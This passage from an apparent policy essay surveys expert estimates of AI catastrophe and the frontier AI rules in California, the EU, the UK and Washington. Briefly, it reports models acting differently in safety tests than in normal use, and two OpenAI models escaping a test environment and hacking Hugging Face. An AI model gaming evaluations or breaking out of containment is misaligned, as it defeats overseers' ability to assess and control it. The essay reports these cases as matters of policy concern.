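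But those legal ties also helped the committee's defenders in court. Murphy could review the schedule because it determined who received free vaccines and which doctors were protected from lawsuits. If ACIP had only published advice, the medical groups would probably have had a much weaker case.

Congress could give ACIP's members fixed terms, let the health secretary dismiss them only for misconduct, and let medical societies nominate some of them. A secretary would then need years, or a new law, to replace the whole committee. The courts might not accept every such limit, though. In June 2025, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, the Supreme Court upheld free coverage of the screenings and drugs that a different expert panel recommends, partly because the secretary can remove that panel's members and block their recommendations. Public Health and Administrative Law Scholars (2026) argue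 that the decision doesn't let the CDC's director bypass ACIP.

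## What AI experts agree on and where they divide

Doctors who defended the old vaccine schedule could point to decades of trials and disease records. Researchers who warn about frontier AI are mostly predicting harms that haven't happened yet, so they rely heavily on estimates. These estimates vary enormously depending on who makes them and exactly what is being estimated.

### The 5% chance of extinction

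The best-known estimate of AI's risk to humanity comes from a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave much higher figures. Even so, 68% of respondents thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly.

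The answers were rough estimates. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question, and the median rose to 10% when the question specified that humans had been unable to control the AI. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks.

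Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions reflected the views of people who already feared extinction. For some, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build AI that beats humans at everything, and he thought almost any answer to those could be made to sound alarming. He wanted researchers to analyse each risk carefully instead. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would wipe people out.

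Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should include the question. She gives a fuller defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. People who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

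This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were more willing to respond. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions also doesn't apply to the 5% figure, which came from a question about AI advances in general. But he is right that respondents were guessing, and Grace herself says people should treat the numbers as rough estimates. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is not confined to a fringe, but it can't reliably tell us how big the risk is. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results.

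### A survey in which 3% named extinction

A University College London survey produced very different results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 replies, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had published AI papers. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable disaster. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The paper concludes that researchers' views are more ordinary than public debate suggests.

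Both survey results could be true of the same researcher. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may worry more about fake videos, which are already here, just as a homeowner who buys fire insurance may worry more about the mortgage. The London question measured which risk worried respondents most, but not how likely they thought the others were.

The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the replies. They separately counted concerns about alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together with the 3%, these add up to about 12%, slightly above the largest single category. The 12% is an upper limit, because the team could put one reply in several categories and some of these worries were mild.

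Self-selection is harder to rule out in the London survey. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but it analysed replies from only 4.3% of the people it invited. AI Impacts paid its respondents and got replies from 15%.

Both surveys are also old for a field that changes this fast. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the approved code at Anthropic, a leading AI company, in January 2025 and more than 80% of it in May 2026. Researchers may have become more worried since 2024, or only more impressed by what AI can do, and nobody seems to have published a comparable survey that would show which.

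### Different experts and different catastrophes

People with a particular interest in AI risk give much higher estimates. When an audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields polled those due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

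Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to make a career of working on it, so the 25% doesn't represent AI researchers in general. But the people at the meeting may understand the danger better than researchers who rarely think about it. Vickers and his team faced the same dilemma when they chose to poll whole fields of science instead of small groups of specialists.

Two studies from 2026 show how much results can differ depending on who is asked and how the questions are worded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts, from 37 countries, gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took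 no further precautions.

The other study is the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel includes experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the experts in an earlier round as 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

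| | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to November 2025 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
| Respondents | Specialists in AI risk, each rating only the risks they knew about | A mixed panel that includes economists |
| Meaning of "catastrophe" | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years |
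| Estimated chance by 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | 0.08% if AI progresses slowly, 1% if it progresses rapidly |

The two results describe different events, and only one makes disaster sound likely. A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people. By contrast, an AI accident that did as much damage as Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion in 2005, would qualify as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. When the institute asked its own panel about an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, the median expert put the chance at 62% by 2050.

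The choice of experts probably matters as well. The Delphi study accepted volunteers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be unusually concerned. The researchers also cautioned in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the study's 18 figures can't be added up to give an overall risk, because the categories overlap.

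Researchers who run these panels can also misdescribe their own results. The institute reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panellists would later say that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened. It corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

### What experts have signed together

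In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the chance of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement as evidence of a "broad consensus". The statement contained no probability, date or policy, which is probably why so many people could sign it.

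An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio also signed this statement, but the heads of the three companies did not.

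The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the nearest equivalent to the IPCC's climate assessments. An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD comments on drafts, but the report endorses no particular policy, according to its *Second Key Update* (2025). The 2026 edition warns that AI models increasingly behave differently in safety tests than in normal use, which makes their risks harder to estimate. It recommends combining several safeguards instead of relying on one. Governments have to approve the IPCC's summaries but not this report, so it probably commits them to less.

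In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the report gathers evidence well but that no institution exists to turn that evidence into an agreed position on policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should try to do this. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI, partly modelled on the IPCC. In its preliminary report, the panel found that most countries can't test frontier models for themselves, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*.

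On 28 September 2026, the University of Cambridge's Programme on AI Science & Policy published the most detailed joint warning so far, a paper by more than 20 researchers including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research build better systems, which then do the research faster still. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. A company whose AI could match them might run the equivalent of millions of researchers and fit years of progress into months, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*.

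As evidence, they cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only light supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Some tentative projections suggest that AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The authors still consider an explosion far from certain. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists what could prevent one, including shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation and training runs that can't be hurried. The median answer among researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 was that the basic argument for an explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

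The paper recommends that governments place auditors inside AI companies, be able to slow or stop dangerous research, and prepare for the consequences. It lists many ways to do this, from reporting requirements to an international agreement on the pace of progress. Agreeing on such a list is easier than deciding which measures to adopt first.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals and power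 grids have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to unfold over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A very capable model can do little harm if it lacks access to money, weapons or important computers, and companies already know how to restrict access and monitor critical systems. They consider an AI takeover speculative. They would rather strengthen society's defences against threats such as cyberattacks than limit who may build powerful models, because such limits would concentrate power in a few companies.

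O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this picture. They also cite a poll of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. But AI has advanced a great deal since those researchers answered.

The rapid automation of work at Anthropic is a problem for the theory because it suggests that at least one kind of organisation can change within months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that an AI company is the easiest place to adopt AI, because its staff understand the tools and don't need a regulator's permission to use them for writing code. But if those companies can automate their own research, AI could become far more capable before hospitals have finished adopting today's models. The theory would then depend more on people keeping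 control over what AI systems can access.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since found more common ground with their opponents. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Both sides agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, that companies should be more open, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that AI able to do almost everything humans can would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years, so much of the dispute is about whether it will arrive that soon.

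### More agreement on oversight than on danger

Experts across these camps support some kinds of oversight. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, in subjects ranging from weapons to discrimination, on 27 possible measures. They most favoured reporting safety incidents, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% agreed that each would help in all four areas of risk the study covered. In the London survey, two-thirds of researchers said the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

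The policy consensus is therefore modest, and it rests on a broad but vague agreement that advanced AI could do serious harm. A legislator who wants companies to report accidents can cite experts on nearly every side. Hinton and Bengio support banning superintelligence, but many other experts would oppose a ban.

Experts disagree as much about timing as about the size of the danger. The leaders polled in February 2026 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a timescale of decades.

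AI experts also disagree about remedies. Most researchers in the London survey wanted advanced models to be open-source, so that anyone could download and change them. Many safety specialists fear that this would make dangerous models impossible to recall. Prominent researchers took opposite sides on California's first frontier AI bill in 2024.

Even the safety leaders disagree about which problems to work on. Nearly three-quarters wanted their field to put more effort into stopping people from using AI to seize power, but they leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing a takeover by AI itself. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed much more money or staff, only 15% chose technical safety research.

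Forecasters are divided about whether governments will act. On the LEAP panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected early action noted that Anthropic had already held back a model voluntarily, which suggested that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such restraint would make government action less necessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI instead. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because the company had already released them.

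### Experts who work for the companies

Senior scientists at AI companies are publicly warning about the dangers of their companies' products, whereas tobacco companies paid scientists to dispute the danger of theirs. Besides Pachocki and Clark, the contributors to the Cambridge paper include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and vice president at Meta. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity, but their employers would have to obey the rules they recommend.

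Their jobs make the warnings more credible in some ways, because they have seen systems that the public has not and strict rules could cost their companies money. But a company can benefit when its staff describe its product as powerful enough to transform the world. Large companies can also afford auditors and paperwork that would burden a small rival, much as Philip Morris could live with regulation that its competitors feared. These possible motives don't show that the warnings are wrong.

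Outside experts can't easily check AI companies' claims because they depend on the companies for much of their evidence. The 26% figure for automated research at Anthropic, for example, is the company's own estimate. The United Nations panel found that safety assurances depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. AI companies could know much more than people who test only their public models, just as tobacco companies knew much more about low-tar cigarettes than outsiders did.

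Leaving out industry scientists, as Vickers and his team did, would reduce the conflict of interest but lose much of the expertise. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI, so the executives who sign warnings may not represent their staff's views. Most respondents overall thought the industry had too much influence over research priorities.

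Moving the debate to a scientific conference would not remove the problem either. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS relies heavily on industry funding and has leaders from industry, but he thinks it could manage these conflicts of interest with disclosure rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. A politician who accused AI experts of serving industry would have much better evidence than Kennedy had against the vaccine committee.

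## Frontier AI rules in California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed another by Wiener, SB 53. Comparing the two bills helps show what a politician will and won't accept from AI experts.

### Two California bills

SB 1047 would have prescribed how developers of the largest models must guard against a catastrophe. They would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or posed an imminent threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish the safety measures they have chosen.

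| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Liability | State could sue over harm or an imminent threat | None for harm, only for breaking the law's own rules |
| Testing | Test for critical harm, and don't release a model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model |
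| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut down models it controls | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The rules differ most in their penalties. Under the formula that the law firm Pillsbury describes, a company that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation of SB 1047 and $300 million for a later one.

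SB 53 makes public some information that companies could previously keep private. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must describe the model's abilities and limits and the results of any risk assessment, including whether outside evaluators took part, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's emergency services office must start publishing anonymous annual summaries of reported incidents by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. It is therefore too early to know how much companies report.

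### What changed in a year

Prominent experts publicly disagreed over SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it. Li warned that it would hurt universities and developers of open models. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry.

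Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, ignored how people would use a model, and was not based on empirical evidence. By Collins and Evans's standard, he overruled Hinton and Bengio legitimately, because he did so openly and other respected experts agreed with him.

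He then asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to study what California should do. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, in June 2025. Bengio and Narayanan gave feedback on a draft, but that doesn't mean they endorsed the result. The group took no position on any bill. It recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of harm and protect whistleblowers, and that independent evaluators check what companies claim.

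The group used the history of tobacco to show why outside checks matter. It pointed out how much information AI companies withheld, though it didn't accuse them of the same conduct as tobacco companies. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce the risks of their models. The group also argued that a government can act on good predictions before any harm occurs, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do.

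Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the working group reported, he added its ideas on disclosure and incident reporting. The California Governor's Office credited the experts when Newsom signed the bill. Its *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes the group's three leaders as saying the law "moves us towards" the principles they had outlined.

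Company opposition had softened by then. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta and OpenAI were much less hostile to it than they had been to SB 1047. But some of the industry's largest companies still spent millions in a last attempt to stop SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

### Why Newsom signed SB 53

Newsom probably signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 mainly because it demanded less of companies. His stated objection to SB 1047 was that it judged models by their size, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds another based on revenue. The working group had defended thresholds as imperfect but necessary, which may have persuaded him. A crude threshold is also easier to accept when the companies above it only have to publish documents.

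According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a July 2025 version of SB 53 would have put the working group's advice on third-party assessments into effect. On this point, the final law only requires companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. This suggests that expert advice was not the main influence on the law, because the working group considered independent checks essential and experts of all kinds favour them.

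Stronger evidence of danger may also have made Newsom keener to sign something, but it doesn't explain why the bill he signed was much weaker than the one he had vetoed. The working group noted that by early 2025 companies were reporting that their models were close to being able to help novices create biological threats.

The experts still had a good deal of influence. They gave Wiener measures to put into a bill and Newsom a reason to sign it. Li's role probably helped, because opponents of SB 1047 could hardly dismiss a group led by one of their allies. If Newsom had appointed only supporters of SB 1047, the report might have had less influence, even if it recommended more.

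New York adopted a similar law without a comparable working group. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state oversight office. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

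New York is only a partly independent test, because companies wanted the two states to have the same rules and New York could copy California's SB 53. Federal politicians were also trying to override state AI laws, which gave both governors a reason to avoid anything that looked extreme. Even so, both governors faced strong industry lobbying, and both removed the power to keep a dangerous model off the market but kept the duty to disclose.

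### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It had no specific rules for a general-purpose model that could screen applicants, write software and give medical advice. The gap became obvious when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still considering the bill. Researchers worried about discrimination and researchers worried about catastrophe both urged legislators to cover general-purpose models.

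The European Parliament added duties for these models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France wanted to protect Mistral, its leading AI company, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. In December negotiators agreed to a compromise with two levels of regulation. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

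ChatGPT affected policy much like a focusing event, although it was a popular product and not a disaster. The EU could respond quickly because it was already discussing a bill. If the Commission had finished the AI Act a year earlier, legislators would have had to reopen it or start again.

The act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Companies can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. One of the chairs was Bengio, who in California had only endorsed a bill that failed. The final code asks developers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, so on this point the experts got more in Europe than in California.

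The code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

### What Europe delayed and what it enforced

By then European leaders were increasingly worried about falling behind the United States and China. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That July, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules on AI models and on high-risk uses of AI.

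The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for the most capable models. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). One likely reason is that the high-risk rules would have imposed costs on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the rules for the most capable models mainly affect a few American companies. Most of those companies had also signed the code, so they had already accepted much of the expense.

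Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them for the first year. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had led work on the act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Benifei urged the EU's AI Office to use its powers more actively.

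Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

So far the office has started with the mildest of these powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models pose a systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Regulators usually collect information before they punish anyone, so this doesn't prove that the office is timid. The office may be understaffed, though. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36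 staff.

### Britain's testing institute and missing bill

Britain invested early in testing AI. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a task force on frontier AI, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and turned the task force into what is now the AI Security Institute. Its specialists test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but only if companies voluntarily give them access.

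The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise that July without publishing a bill. In early 2025 ministers delayed a planned short bill, reportedly to stay close to the Trump administration. In June they put it off again in favour of a broader bill, which has not appeared either.

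In autumn 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, but this is not a ban on training. Copyright law also does not make a model safe if a company trains it abroad and sells it in Britain.

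Two parliamentary committees disagreed with the government. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law, and the government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a legal right for the government to examine a model before release, a power to halt one and a mandatory system for reporting incidents. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation offers no guarantee when a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe.

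Prime Minister Andy Burnham described the danger in much stronger terms than Narayan. On 30 November he told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, and read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

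Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Cambridge paper had recommended the same thing two months earlier.

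Burnham's statement shows that experts can persuade a head of government quickly when they work for the government and he asks for their advice. The latest budget also provides £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). However, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for a British AI bill, and that Burnham indicated international principles should come first.

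Britain has a reasonable case for waiting. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. If it made strict demands on its own, companies might release their models there later or cooperate less with the institute. Burnham can also use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek agreement at the group's summit in November 2027. But he acknowledged that governments may need to start introducing safeguards before then.

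National rules can make companies more willing to accept an international agreement, as the prospect of American limits on CFCs did with DuPont. AI companies have less reason to want such an agreement if Britain requires nothing of them in the meantime. A law that only gave the AI Security Institute a right to test models before release would be a modest change, since the leading companies already allow some of this testing, but it would stop them from withdrawing access when they expected an unwelcome result.

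## Frontier AI policy in Washington, 2025 to 2026

California and New York passed their frontier AI laws while President Trump and many Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. The federal government still had no comparable law in early December 2026. But in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, a step that neither state's law would have allowed.

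### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband. Supporters said companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. Most state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

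The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the ban and then changed her mind. Once the ban was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. By that November, Republicans were already looking for another way to pass it, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

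When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can preempt one. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order doesn't seem to have deterred many states. Six months later they were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

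In June 2026 the White House tried bargaining with Congress instead. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) describes an offer to pass federal laws on children's online safety, AI copies of people's voices and faces, and age checks in exchange for blocking state AI laws.

### Why the administration intervened in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company feared what hackers would do with it. OpenAI then announced its own cybersecurity model. The law firm A&O Shearman, in an article republished by Mondaq, says the two announcements reshaped the administration's approach by drawing attention to the risks to critical infrastructure and national security.

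Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed an order on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical.

The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. The Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing programme that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.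 The new order gives no specifics on safety testing (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026) and expressly rules out mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The administration acted much more forcefully ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable. Fable was a more limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public that week. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

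The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic complied but said it disagreed with how officials had handled the matter. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

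The administration already accepted security as a reason to act. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes concerns that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Officials could worry about this without believing any forecast about superintelligence, because the models already existed. Keeping them from foreigners also fitted Trump's aim of staying ahead of China, so he did not have to concede that American companies needed regulating.

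The administration also already had the power to control exports. Congress had delegated that power to the executive branch long before anyone thought of applying it to chatbots, much as it had delegated power over tariffs, so the administration did not have to win a vote or persuade an industry.

A less flattering explanation is that the administration disliked Anthropic. The two had been in a public dispute since the winter, when the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models. That may have made officials more willing to send such a drastic letter, but it can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. After what happened to Anthropic, companies have good reason to volunteer their next models for testing.

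Companies and outside experts can't tell what standard a model has to meet under the administration's voluntary scheme. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the scheme, according to The Information. A system that depends on officials' discretion can also end as soon as they lose interest.

### The September warnings

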